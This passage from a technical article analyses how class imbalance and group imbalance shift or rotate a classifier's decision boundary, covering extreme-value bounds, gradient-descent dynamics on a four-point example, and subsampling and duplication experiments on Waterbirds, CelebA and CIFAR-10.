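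Throwing away 9,900 of the negative examples makes the two classes reach equally far on average. Random variation in the sample still typically puts the boundary 0.2 or 0.3 to one side of zero. But even at 0.3, the error rate of the class nearer the boundary is only 0.011%, less than a quarter of the small class's error rate with all the data.

If the two classes are uniformly distributed instead, the same imbalance moves the boundary by less than 0.02. No example of either class lies within two units of zero, so this movement causes no errors.

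### What the theorems guarantee

The central result of extreme value theory, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the largest of n independent draws. If its distribution settles down after suitable shifting and rescaling, the limit has one of three forms. The Gumbel form covers Gaussians and exponentials, whose tails never end but thin out quickly. The Weibull form covers distributions with a finite end point, such as the uniform. The Fréchet form covers heavier tails, such as those of the Pareto distribution, and Chaudhuri and colleagues do not analyse it. (Their abstract speaks of "heavy tails", but extreme value theory counts the Gaussian as light-tailed.)

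Their Theorem 2 deals with the Gumbel form. Let N be the size of the large class and n the size of the small one. The largest of n draws is roughly U(n) + a_n·Z, where Z is random and a_n sets the size of the fluctuation. Define

λ = max(a_N, a_n)·log(3/δ) / (U(N) − U(n)),

which compares the luck in the extremes with the systematic gap between them. For large enough samples, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

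- the boundary from all the data is at least ½(U(N) − U(n))(1 − λ) from the centre, on the small class's side,
- the boundary after subsampling is at most ½λ(U(N) − U(n)) from the centre.

When λ is small, the error rate of the worse-off class is about 1/N after subsampling. With all the data it is about 1 − F((U(N) + U(n))/2), which lies between 1/N and 1/n. The theorem assumes that the class centres move apart as N grows, because otherwise the lengthening tails would overlap and no linear boundary could fit the training set.

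For the Gaussian example above, λ is about 0.8 at δ = 0.1. The theorem guarantees a shift of at least 0.14 with all the data and at most 0.56 after subsampling. These bounds are too loose to distinguish the two methods, although their typical shifts differ clearly.

Theorem 3 sharpens the result for Gaussians. With β = n/N, the shift from all the data is of order

log(1/β) / (2√(2 log n)),

while the subsampled boundary stays within a constant divided by the same square root. The theorem also bounds the error rates of the worse-off class, and the guaranteed ratio between them grows as β^(−1/12). Making the imbalance a hundred times worse therefore raises this ratio by a factor of only 1.5. With the constants included, the bounds on the error rates do not separate until the large class outnumbers the small one by more than a hundred trillion to one. Theorem 3 establishes the direction of the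 effect, but the calculation from typical extremes is a far better guide to its size.

Theorem 4 covers the Weibull form, for classes whose edges just touch. It proves that, with a fixed positive probability, the boundary from all the data is at least as close to the centre as the subsampled one. For uniform classes this probability is at least 1/16, minus a small term. This result is weaker than the paper's summary that the two methods perform equally well, but the summary is right for uniform classes. When N is much larger than n, both boundaries miss the centre by about 1/(2n) of a class's width on average. Using all the data always shifts the boundary toward the small class, while subsampling can shift it to either side.

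### Unequal groups inside balanced classes

A dataset with more camels than cows has class imbalance. Group imbalance can occur even when the two classes are the same size, if most of the cows appear on grass and most of the camels on sand. Unlike class imbalance, it leaves the boundary passing through the centre, by symmetry, but rotates it toward the spurious feature, which here is the background.

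Suppose the four groups have centres at (±μ, ±ψ), where the first coordinate is the invariant feature and the second the spurious one. Each majority group has N examples, each minority group has n, and the examples scatter equally in all directions around their centre. Tilt the boundary by an angle φ, so that the score is x_inv·cos φ + x_sp·sin φ. The nearest examples are then typically at these distances from the boundary:

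- majority: μ·cos φ + ψ·sin φ − U(N)
- minority: μ·cos φ − ψ·sin φ − U(n)

With no tilt, the majority comes closer, because its larger sample has more extreme points. A tilt moves the majority away from the boundary and brings the minority nearer. The smaller of the two distances is greatest when they are equal, which happens at

sin φ = (U(N) − U(n)) / (2ψ).

The tilt stops earlier if it reaches the direction (μ, ψ), which maximizes the majority's distance from the boundary. Training without the minority examples would lead to the same direction.

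With centres at (±4, ±2), 10,000 examples in each majority group and 100 in each minority group, the boundary tilts by about 20 degrees, and the weights are in the ratio 0.94 to 0.35. The tilted boundary misclassifies 0.11% of new minority examples, compared with 0.003% for an untilted one. Sample size alone produces this geometric skew (κ is about 0.17), since each group has the same scatter around its centre. The task isn't strictly easy-to-learn, because Gaussian tails leave the invariant feature with a small error rate.

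Chaudhuri and colleagues proved results for both ends of this range. Theorem 6 applies when the gap in reach between the majority and the minority is at least 2ψ, plus a small allowance for chance. The max-margin classifier then converges to the one that training without minority examples would produce, and subsampling the groups gives a lower worst-group error. Theorem 7 applies when the gap becomes negligible next to 2ψ as the data grow, and the classifier then converges to the invariant one. Uniform groups satisfy this second condition.

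Theorem 6 applies only to fairly weak backgrounds. For shape alone to separate the classes, μ must exceed U(N), so any ψ that meets the theorem's condition is less than half of μ. In the paper's Gaussian illustration, with n = √N (for example, n = 100 and N = 10,000), the spurious weight is at most 12% of the invariant weight. Stronger backgrounds fall between the cases the two theorems cover, and the formula for sin φ gives the typical tilt there.

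The contrast between Gaussian and uniform data also depends on how the minority grows. If n is the square root of N, the gap in reach between Gaussian groups widens without limit. If the correlation level stays fixed, the gap shrinks to zero, and Theorem 7 applies to Gaussians as well. But the gap shrinks too slowly to help much. At a ratio of 100 to 1, it is 1.39 standard deviations when the groups have 10,000 and 100 points, and still 0.86 when they have 100 million and one million.

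### Many features

The same paper extends these results to any number of features, but the conditions for unequal classes become severe. Theorem 5 assumes that many of the large class's outlying points reach more than four times as far as the furthest point of the small class. This assumption keeps the direction of the boundary nearly correct, so that only its position matters. With Gaussian tails and 100 examples in the small class, the large class would need more than 10²⁰ examples to meet this condition. The theorems for unequal groups extend under almost the same conditions as in two dimensions.

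When the number of features is comparable to the number of examples, a few extreme points no longer determine the boundary. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, simulated 10,000 examples with 4,000 features and 15% of the examples in the small class. More than half of the small class's training examples lay exactly on the margin. With so many features, a linear classifier can use the noise in individual training examples to move those that would otherwise fall short of the margin onto it. The two classes share a limit on the total adjustment, and correcting a small class uses little of it. New examples receive no such adjustment, so the classifier does much worse on the small class at test time than in training.

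Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern of scores, a bell curve cut off at the margin, in gene-expression data and in features that pretrained networks extracted from photographs and film reviews. In simulations with 100 examples and 200 features, the small class's error rate approached 100% as its share of the data fell toward zero.

Part of this damage again comes from a misplaced boundary. In their theory, for a range of moderate signal strengths and extreme imbalance, the standard classifier gets almost every small-class example wrong, while a suitable shift of the constant b brings both error rates close to zero. But even with the best constant, the error rate is higher the more unequal the classes are, so imbalance also worsens the direction of the weights. The distinction between class imbalance, which moves the boundary, and group imbalance, which rotates it, is therefore exact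 only when there are few features.

*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) uses a Gaussian model to show one cause of the damage to the weights. The classifier has a separate weight vector for each class, and noise from the examples of large classes comes to dominate the weight vectors of small classes. The paper also notes that reweighting the examples has little effect on a model that can fit them all.

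### Subsampling on real data

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested their account on Waterbirds, the bird photographs with pasted backgrounds, and CelebA, the celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour. They trained a standard image network on all the examples. For the subsampled version, they froze the network's features and retrained only the last, linear layer on groups of equal size. Since their theory fits low dimensions best, they repeated the comparison with the 2,048 features compressed into four combinations that accounted for about 99% of the variance.

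| Dataset and features | Average accuracy, all data | Worst group, all data | Average accuracy, subsampled | Worst group, subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 2,048 | 89% | 63% | 93% | 88% |
| Waterbirds, 4 | 88% | 66% | 94% | 89% |
| CelebA, 2,048 | 95% | 36% | 91% | 83% |
| CelebA, 4 | 95% | 40% | 90% | 83% |

A linear layer with four inputs has little capacity to memorise individual photographs, so noise in thousands of spare features can't fully explain the gap. However, the network that produced the features was trained on all of the same images and may have memorised some of them. The evidence for the role of tails is weaker. The four groups did not look uniform when plotted along the leading features, but the paper doesn't compare the measured position of the boundary with the position predicted from the tails, or repeat the test on a real dataset without tails.

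*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) provided the practical finding behind the theory. It compared training methods on four benchmarks: Waterbirds; CelebA; MultiNLI, where negation words such as "never" and "nobody" tend to appear with contradiction between two sentences; and CivilComments, where mentions of identity groups tend to appear in toxic comments. Subsampling the groups to equal size raised average worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 78.8%, while a more elaborate method that minimises the loss of the worst group reached 80.5%. On Waterbirds, subsampling left only 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet worst-group accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.1%. The 85.5% is much higher than the 63% in the table because Idrissi and colleagues chose the training settings, including when to stop, by worst-group accuracy on validation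 data.

Subsampling the classes without regard to groups did worse than using the data unchanged. The average fell to 69.6%, and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell from 61.3% to 51.2%.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) attributes the effect of class subsampling, which cuts the larger class to the size of the smaller one, to which class contains the small groups. Subsampling improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where the only small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class. All 1,387 of them are kept, and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. Subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where the larger class, landbirds, has a small group of its own, the 184 landbirds on water. Only about 56 of these remain after subsampling.

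This fits the geometry. Balancing the classes corrects a shifted boundary, but the rotation comes from the ratio between the groups within a class, which random subsampling leaves unchanged. If the landbird groups had Gaussian tails, the gap in reach between them would grow slightly, from 0.90 to 1.01 standard deviations, because both samples are smaller.

Throwing away data has a drawback that the theory of tails leaves out. In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) analyzed irrelevant features that take two values with equal probability. The chance that such a feature has the same value in all n examples of the small class is 2^(1−n). With ten examples, this is 1 in 512, so about 98 of 50,000 such features would seem to identify the class. Examples of the large class can expose the coincidence, because about half of them will have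 the same value.

The researchers tested this on microscope images of tissue from different hospitals, with the hospital as a spurious feature that matched the label in 90% of the images. The small class had 100 examples. Average accuracy across the groups was lowest when the classes were equal in size. It rose as they added examples of the large class, then fell at a ratio of 30 to 1. In the tests without this confounder, the size of the small class mattered more than the ratio. With ordinary training and 100 small-class images, going from 10 to 1 to 30 to 1 lowered the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) from 86.9 to 85.3. Doubling the small class while keeping the ratio at 10 to 1 raised the score from 86.9 to 92.0.

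Discarding data is therefore most useful when the extra examples mainly shift the decision boundary, and less useful when they help the model rule out chance patterns. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports that imbalance itself improves robustness in some trained networks.

### Equal counts, unequal spread

The reach of a class depends on its scatter as well as its size. Suppose both classes have 100 examples, centred at −4 and +4, but the positive class has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. The positive class now reaches 3.49 from its centre, and the boundary moves 0.58 toward the narrower class. The wider class still has the higher error rate, 0.11% against 0.03%, because the boundary hasn't moved far enough to offset the extra scatter. Subsampling can't help, since the counts are already equal.

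Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, studied this effect in many dimensions. The spectrum of a class is the list of variances of its features along their principal directions, and spectral imbalance is a difference in spectra between classes. For a linear classifier with weights w, no constant term and Gaussian classes centred at +c and −c, the error rate of class y is

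Q( w·c / √(wᵀΣ_y w) ),

where Σ_y is the covariance matrix of the class and Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds t. The numerator is the same for both classes, so the class with more variance along w makes more errors.

Kaushik and colleagues then measured the spectra of ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, which have nearly equal numbers of images, in the features of 11 pretrained image networks. Classes with larger variances tended to have lower accuracy. The strongest correlation between accuracy and a single variance in the spectrum averaged −0.69 across the networks, and the correlation between accuracy and the spectrum's overall scale averaged −0.68. A score of how unequal a network's spectra were had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy gap between its best and worst hundred classes. These correlations don't establish that unequal spectra cause the accuracy gaps,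 and they don't explain why training produces unequal spectra.

Groups within a class differ in the same way. LaBonte and colleagues trained models with balanced classes on the four benchmarks that Idrissi and colleagues had used, then compared the largest variance of each group's features. Within each class, the smaller group's value was at least as large as the larger group's in all but one run. The theorems of Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that all groups have the same scatter. When the scatter differs, equal numbers of examples need not give equal reach or equal error rates.

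### Class imbalance during training

Unequal classes also affect deep networks long before training approaches its final boundary. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, trained a network on two classes in a ratio of 60 to 1, using the whole training set at every step. Within the first pass, the network labelled every example of the large class correctly and every example of the small class incorrectly. Accuracy on the small class recovered only much later.

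The explanation lies in how the gradients of the two classes add up. Let g_small and g_large be their contributions to the gradient, α the angle between them, and C = ‖g_large‖/‖g_small‖. For a small step size η, one step of gradient descent changes the small class's loss by about

−η‖g_small‖²·(1 + C·cos α).

The loss falls only if the bracket is positive. When C is 1, this holds unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. When C is 60, the bracket is negative once the angle between them exceeds 91 degrees. Each step then increases the loss on the small class, until the large class is fitted well enough that its gradient has shrunk.

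To check this, Francazi and colleagues rescaled the two gradients to equal length at every step. The initial drop disappeared, and after about 200 passes the network had outperformed the best result that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500. Rescaling was not enough when each step used a small random batch. Such a batch contains very few examples of the small class, so the direction of their average gradient is noisy, and rescaling changes only its length. Filling every batch with equal numbers of examples from both classes removed the drop there too.

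The ratio C follows the class counts early in training but not later, and a difference in difficulty between the classes can also affect it. These effects don't depend on the tails of the data. Exact copies of the large class's examples would enlarge its gradient just as new examples do, but they would not change its convex hull, and so would not move the max-margin boundary.

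## How statistical skew slows gradient descent

On the four-point dataset, the max-margin classifier ignores the background at every correlation level p below 1. But Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier trained by gradient descent for any finite time uses the background whenever p is above 0.5, and uses it more as p increases. They call the imbalance in counts statistical skew.

Their simulation used 2,048 training points with B = 1, the logistic loss, random batches of 32 examples and a learning rate (step size) of 0.001. They tracked the background's share of the weight norm, w_sp/√(w_inv² + w_sp²). This share must eventually reach zero, but after long training it still seemed stuck at a value that was higher for larger p.

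### The first steps

Under the exponential loss, gradient descent moves the weights along the average of y·x·e^(−y·h(x)) over the training examples. At the start all weights are zero, so every score is zero and every example counts equally. The first step therefore follows the plain average of y·x. For shape this average is 1. For the background it is

pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B.

With p = 0.9 and B = 1, the first step adds 0.8 units of weight to the background for every unit it adds to shape, whereas with p = 0.5 it adds nothing to the background.

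The factor 2p − 1 also affects early training in some nonlinear models. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) proved in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that, in very wide networks, the spurious feature dominates at first if its strength times 2p − 1 exceeds the invariant feature's strength.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe the first step as a misstep that is hard for gradient descent to undo. The gradients shrink as the loss falls, so later steps take an extremely long time to remove the background's influence. The four-point example is simple enough for us to check this account exactly.

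### An exact solution for the four points

Let training proceed in infinitesimal steps from zero weights, with the exponential loss, B = 1 and no constant term. Every majority example then has the score r = w_inv + w_sp, and every minority example has the score q = w_inv − w_sp. The average loss is

p·e^(−r) + (1 − p)·e^(−q),

and following its negative gradient gives

dw_inv/dt = p·e^(−r) + (1 − p)·e^(−q),

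dw_sp/dt = p·e^(−r) − (1 − p)·e^(−q).

Adding and subtracting these equations separates the two groups:

dr/dt = 2p·e^(−r) and dq/dt = 2(1 − p)·e^(−q).

The first of these means that e^r grows at the constant rate 2p, starting from 1. The second means the same for e^q at the rate 2(1 − p). Therefore

w_inv + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt),

w_inv − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

Half the sum of the two right-hand sides is the weight on shape, and half their difference is the weight on the background.

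| Training time, t | w_inv, p = 0.9 | w_sp, p = 0.9 | w_sp/w_inv, p = 0.6 | w_sp/w_inv, p = 0.9 | w_sp/w_inv, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At the simulation's learning rate, t = 100 corresponds to 100,000 steps, or about 1,600 passes through the 2,048 points. Reaching t = 1,000,000 would take a billion steps, or nearly 16 million passes, so the flat curves in the simulation are to be expected.

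Within any feasible training time, the classifier's reliance on the background depends far more on the correlation level p than on the training time t. It is still higher at p = 0.99 and t = 1,000,000 than at p = 0.6 and t = 1.

### The background's weight does not fall

In the table, the ratio w_sp/w_inv shrinks while w_sp itself keeps rising. It approaches a ceiling of

½ ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is 1.10 for p = 0.9, 0.20 for p = 0.6 and 2.30 for p = 0.99. Gradient descent never removes any of the weight it put on the background. The background loses influence only because the weight on shape grows past it.

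The ceiling is the value of w_sp at which the two groups' effects on its gradient cancel. Examples with lower scores affect the gradient more. At p = 0.9 there are nine majority examples for every minority example, so the effects cancel only when each minority example has nine times the effect of a majority example. Under the exponential loss, this requires the minority score to be lower by ln 9, or about 2.2. The gap between the scores equals 2w_sp, so w_sp settles at about 1.1.

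Unequal counts can push a good classifier toward the background at any stage of training, not only at the start. Suppose training begins from a classifier that already ignores the background, with w_inv = 5 and w_sp = 0, and continues on data with p = 0.9. The solution is the same as before except that e⁵ replaces the 1 inside each logarithm. The ratio w_sp/w_inv rises from 0 to 0.06 at t = 100 and 0.13 at t = 1,000, then falls to 0.08 at t = 1,000,000.

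This agrees with the formula of Soudry and colleagues, in which the weights equal the max-margin solution times log t, plus a remainder. On the four points, all of the background's weight is in the remainder. They also derived the remainder's limit when the support vectors span the data, and on the four points its background component is again ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). Their result holds for the logistic loss and any small enough fixed step size, so the ceiling also applies to gradient descent with finite steps.

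The logistic loss changes the early numbers slightly. The equations for the two groups still separate, and they give

r + e^r = 1 + 2pt and q + e^q = 1 + 2(1 − p)t.

For p = 0.9, w_sp rises to about 1.14 near t = 55 and then slowly falls to 1.10. The ratio w_sp/w_inv is 0.28 at t = 100, compared with 0.26 under the exponential loss. By t = 1,000,000, the two losses give the same ratio to two decimal places.

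### Why the correction takes so long

The ratio can fall only as fast as w_inv grows, and w_inv grows roughly as ln t. Halving the ratio means doubling w_inv, which requires roughly squaring the training time. At p = 0.9, the ratio reaches 0.10 at t ≈ 98,000 and 0.05 at t ≈ 6 billion.

Shrinking gradients explain the slowness well here. If the weights moved along the same path at a constant speed of 1, they would reach the values in the last row of the table in less than 14 units of time instead of a million. Nacson and colleagues proved more generally that, for linear classifiers with the exponential loss, making the step size inversely proportional to the size of the gradient improves the margin's rate of convergence from 1/log t to log t/√t.

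*Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that a simple schedule of growing steps makes convergence exponentially fast. Momentum can also make the margin converge faster, according to the related-work survey in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026). The 1/ln t rate therefore depends on using gradient descent with fixed steps as well as on the dataset.

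The choice of optimiser matters for a similar reason. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) analyses a task with many classes in which all examples of a class are identical and different classes share no features. Under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, the loss of a class that makes up a fraction π of the data falls as 1/(πt), so a class ten times rarer takes ten times as long to reach the same loss. The minority group's loss on the four points follows the same pattern, falling as 1/(1 + 2(1 − p)t). At p = 0.9, the minority takes nine times as long as the majority to reach any given score.

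Kunstner and colleagues compared this with sign descent, a simplified form of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount regardless of its gradient's size. With sign descent, the loss of every class falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the class's frequency. They note that their setting favours sign descent because each class has its own input coordinate.

On the same four points, sign descent grows both weights at the same speed until w_sp reaches its ceiling, where it stays while w_inv keeps growing. For p = 0.9, the ratio w_sp/w_inv is 1 until t = 1.1, which is worse than under gradient descent. It then falls as 1.1/t, reaching about 0.01 at t = 100. Even at p = 0.51, the classifier relies on the background as much as on shape early in training, but that phase is very short.

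### When the remaining weight causes errors

Moving a training animal to the other background turns a majority example into a minority example, or the reverse. With B = 1, the minority's score ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t) is positive as soon as training starts, so flipping the background without changing its magnitude never changes a prediction. OOD accuracy on the four points is therefore 100%, even when the correlation reverses completely.

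Enlarging the background causes errors when the background disagrees with the label and its size exceeds w_inv/w_sp. For p = 0.9, this threshold is 3.8 times the training size at t = 100 and 12 times at t = 1,000,000. In the cow example, the sand would have to be several times more vivid than any sand in the training photographs to cause an error.

A weaker invariant feature has the same effect as a stronger background. Suppose a new animal has an unusual or partly hidden shape, so that x_inv is 0.25y instead of y. On the wrong background, its score at t = 100 is 0.25 × 4.12 − 1.08 = −0.05, so the model narrowly misclassifies it. At t = 1,000,000 the score is 2.2, and the prediction is correct. Real images vary in how clearly they show the invariant feature, so statistical skew could reduce accuracy on them even if the background feature stays the same size.

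The size of the background during training, B, also matters. After the first step, minority examples have a score proportional to 1 − B²(2p − 1), which is negative if B is large enough. With B = 2, the classifier mislabels the whole minority group until t ≈ 3 for p = 0.9, and until t ≈ 43 for p = 0.99. This resembles the early collapse that Francazi and colleagues observed in the small class of an imbalanced dataset.

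The background's contribution to the score, B·w_sp, has the same ceiling for every B, but when the background is faint (small B), the contribution grows too slowly to ever get close to that ceiling. With B = 0.1 and p = 0.9, it starts at 0.80% of the contribution from shape and is still 0.78% at t = 1,000,000, so the classifier's small reliance on the background hardly fades.

### The theorem for general tasks

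Nagarajan and colleagues extended the result to all easy-to-learn tasks, in which the invariant features can have many dimensions and vary from example to example. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The classifier is linear, with no constant term, and starts at zero weights.
- Training minimises the exponential loss in infinitesimal steps.
- The invariant features have exactly the same distribution in the majority and minority groups of the training set.

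The last assumption removes geometric skew, so the max-margin classifier puts no weight on the spurious feature. In informal terms, their Theorem 2 states that the ratio of the spurious contribution to the invariant one, B·w_sp/|w_inv·x_inv|, lies between two multiples of 1/ln t:

- at least a constant times ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t,
- at most a constant times ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t.

Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5 and increase with p. Earlier convergence results had shown the slow 1/ln t rate. These bounds add the dependence on p, which explains why the effect of a stronger correlation takes longer to fade.

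The proof starts from the assumption of identical invariant features, which lets the loss split into two factors. Write E for the average of e^(−y·w_inv·x_inv), which is the same in both groups. Then

dw_sp/dt = E·B·(p·e^(−B·w_sp) − (1 − p)·e^(B·w_sp)).

The argument then has three steps.

1. Find the ceiling. The bracket is positive for small w_sp and reaches zero at w_sp = (1/2B)·ln(p/(1 − p)). Starting from zero, the weight can never cross this value.

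2. Bound the invariant contribution. The max-margin solution involves only the invariant features, so the formula of Soudry and colleagues implies that y·w_inv·x_inv grows in proportion to ln t. For large t it lies between ½ ln(1 + t) and 2M·ln(1 + t), where M is the largest score that the max-margin classifier gives to any training example. Dividing the ceiling by the smaller of these gives the upper bound.

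3. Show that w_sp does not stay near zero. Since E is at least (1 + t)^(−2M), integrating the equation gives a positive lower limit on the weight, w_sp ≥ (1/B)·ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p)))], with c = 2(2M − 1)/B². Dividing by 2M·ln(1 + t) gives the lower bound.

The informal statement replaces c with 1, so it omits the effect of the background's size. When B is small, c is large and the lower bound is close to zero, which matches the faint-background example.

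The lower bound is also loose. On the four points with B = 1 and p = 0.9, it guarantees only that w_sp eventually exceeds 0.23, whereas the true limit is 1.10. In every task that meets the assumptions, w_sp converges to its ceiling. The invariant weights must grow without limit to bring the loss to zero, which requires the total of E over time to be infinite, and an infinite total is also enough to bring w_sp to its ceiling. For the training examples nearest the boundary, the ratio of the two contributions is therefore close to ½ ln(p/(1 − p))/ln t late in training.

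The paper's appendix also analyses the four points separately, in Theorem 5 for the exponential loss and Theorem 6 for the logistic loss. These proofs contain several slips. The differential equation for the minority has the majority's score in its exponent, and the formula for w_sp loses its factor of ½ partway through. The upper bound in Theorem 6 uses ln((1 − p)/p), which is negative, instead of ln(p/(1 − p)). Even with the sign corrected, that bound is slightly too low for strong correlations. At p = 0.99 and t = 1,000,000, it caps the ratio at 0.175, but the exact solution gives 0.188. These errors don't affect the conclusion that the ratio falls as 1/ln t and is larger for larger p.

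### How far the assumptions reach

Zero starting weights and infinitesimal steps simplify the analysis, but the ceiling on the four points holds without them. The assumption about the groups is much stronger, because it requires every majority animal to have an exact counterpart in the minority group, on the other background. Random samples of varied photographs almost never satisfy this, although researchers can arrange it by copying examples, as in the duplication test. In an ordinary dataset, gradient descent moves slowly toward a max-margin classifier that may itself rely on the background.

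Nagarajan and colleagues created statistical skew in a non-image dataset. The task was to separate people with lower and higher levels of obesity using 20 features such as height, weight and habits. The spurious feature was the use of public transport. They built two training sets of 500 examples in which the majority and minority groups had the same number of distinct people, but duplicates raised the majority's share to 75% in one set and 85% in the other. They then trained a linear classifier for 10,000 passes, far more than it needed to fit the data. The weight on public transport shrank very slowly relative to the other weights, and more slowly at 85% than at 75%.

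In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) studied a related delay, which arises when training fits only the majority at first and the minority afterwards. They proved that reducing the remaining distance to the final solution by a factor of 1/ε takes at least (1/Λ)·ln(1/ε) units of time, where Λ bounds the curvature of the loss. They also measured how much longer deep networks had to train to reach 90% accuracy on the minority's training examples as well as on the whole training set.

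In an experiment on CIFAR-10, one of the ten classes was cut from 5,000 images to 50. A standard 18-layer network then needed 292% more training to catch up on that class. It needed 113% more with 1,500 images and no extra training with 4,000. The largest network tested, with 101 layers, still needed 145% more training with 50 images. On census data in which high-income women made up 3% of the training set, the extra training was 416%.

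These delays support the general point that gradient descent fits small groups late, but they do not measure statistical skew. The small class had few images and few distinct ones, so counts and geometry changed together. The delay also ended when the network fitted the minority's training examples, whereas in the four-point example the background still influences the classifier long after it has fitted every point. Finally, the theory of Bachoc and colleagues assumes a loss whose minima lie at finite weights. Near such a minimum the remaining error shrinks exponentially, so the correction is much faster than 1/ln t.

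*Bias in Motion* (2024) describes another model of training in which the early reliance on the spurious feature is temporary. The classifier first aligns with that feature but ends up almost perfectly aligned with the true rule.

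## Experiments that separate the two skews

Ordinary data usually contain both skews. If a collection has 900 cows on grass and 100 on sand, the cows on sand are outnumbered and also easier to fit by shape alone. Removing some of them makes both skews worse. If a network trained on these photographs misclassifies new cows on sand, we can't tell from its accuracy which skew caused the errors.

Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two skews by adding exact copies of majority examples to the training set. Each copy repeats an existing max-margin constraint, so the max-margin classifier and the ratio κ stay the same. But the gradient changes, because an example that appears ten times contributes to it ten times.

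### Building the control and skewed sets

The test needs a starting set with neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues built one, and then skewed it, as follows.

1. Take a set of images without any spurious feature.
2. Make two versions of every image. In one the added spurious feature agrees with the label, and in the other it disagrees. These are the majority and minority groups.
3. Pool the two groups to form the control set. The groups are equal in size, so p = 0.5, and they contain the same images, so κ = 1.
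4. Draw examples at random from the majority group, with repeats, and add them to the control set until the majority outnumbers the minority about ten to one. This is the skewed set.
5. Train the same kind of network on each set, and compare their accuracy when the spurious feature changes.

A linear max-margin classifier would ignore the spurious feature in both sets, because the upper bound on the feature's weight, 1/κ − 1, is zero. If the network trained on the skewed set relies on the feature more than the network trained on the other set, the difference in counts must be the cause.

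They ran the test on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, where the spurious feature has ten possible values, one for each class.

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 with coloured lines |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct images | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Versions of each image | 2 | 10 |
| Size of control set | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Copies added | 270,000 | 405,000 |
| Size of skewed set | 330,000 | 455,000 |
| Majority to minority, control set | 1 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
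| Majority to minority, skewed set | 10 to 1 | 9.1 to 1 |

Because step 4 draws examples at random, the number of extra copies varies from image to image. The average is nine, but an image often gets as few as six or as many as twelve. The skewed sets therefore only approximately satisfy the assumption of identical groups in the theorem on statistical skew. The uneven copying does not change the max-margin classifier.

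### Digits with an extra channel

The two classes were again 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The spurious feature was a second image channel in which every pixel was either zero or a constant B. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a three-layer network, once with B = 0.1 and once with B = 1. At test time they varied B and made the channel agree with the label on either every image or none.

The network trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy under these shifts than the one trained on the control set. The paper plots the accuracies and states only the direction of the difference. (One sentence in its appendix has the researchers copying the minority group, but the main text and the definition of the skewed set make clear that they copied the majority.)

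The skewed set is 5.5 times as large as the control set, so one pass through it takes 5.5 times as many steps. The four-point dataset shows what this does to the comparison. Let τ be the training time on the control set, and give both classifiers the same number of passes. The exact solution for the exponential loss then gives these scores:

| | Majority score | Minority score |
|---|---|---|
| Control set | ln(1 + τ) | ln(1 + τ) |
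| Skewed set | ln(1 + 10τ) | ln(1 + τ) |

The minority's score is the same in both cases, because each minority example enters the gradient once per pass. The copies raise only the majority's score, partly by increasing the weight on the background. This weight approaches ½ ln 10, or about 1.15, but stays at zero in the control set.

On the four points, the model fits the minority no worse when trained on the skewed set, so a test that varied only the correlation could miss the effect. The shifts in B are therefore an important part of the experiment.

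### Coloured lines on CIFAR-10

In the ten-class task, each image has a vertical line through the middle of each of its three colour channels and a horizontal line through the first channel. These four lines replace the original pixels. Each line has one of two brightness levels, 0.5 + 0.5B or 0.5 − 0.5B, so there are 16 possible patterns. Nagarajan and colleagues assigned a different pattern to each of the ten classes.

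The first experiment used this dataset without duplication. Half of the images in each class carried the pattern of their own class, and the other half carried one of the other nine patterns at random. A 20-layer residual network lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy when the correlation changed at test time.

Here p = 0.5 is a strong correlation, because with ten patterns no correlation means p = 0.1, not 0.5 as in a two-class task. The researchers attribute the drop to geometric skew, because the weights of such a network move further from their starting point when it has to fit more images. But this result cannot separate the two skews, because each class's own pattern was also nine times as common in that class as any other single pattern.

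In the duplication test, each of 5,000 images appears once with each of the ten patterns. This makes a control set of 50,000 examples in which the pattern carries no information about the class. Then 405,000 copies were drawn from the 5,000 examples whose pattern matched their class.

The paper gives the resulting ratio as 10 to 1, but the count in an appendix footnote is wrong. It starts from nine matching examples per image, when the control set has only one. The correct count is 82 matching examples for every 9 that don't match, or 9.1 to 1. However, the right pattern is 82 times as common as any single wrong one, so in that sense the imbalance is far stronger than in the digit task.

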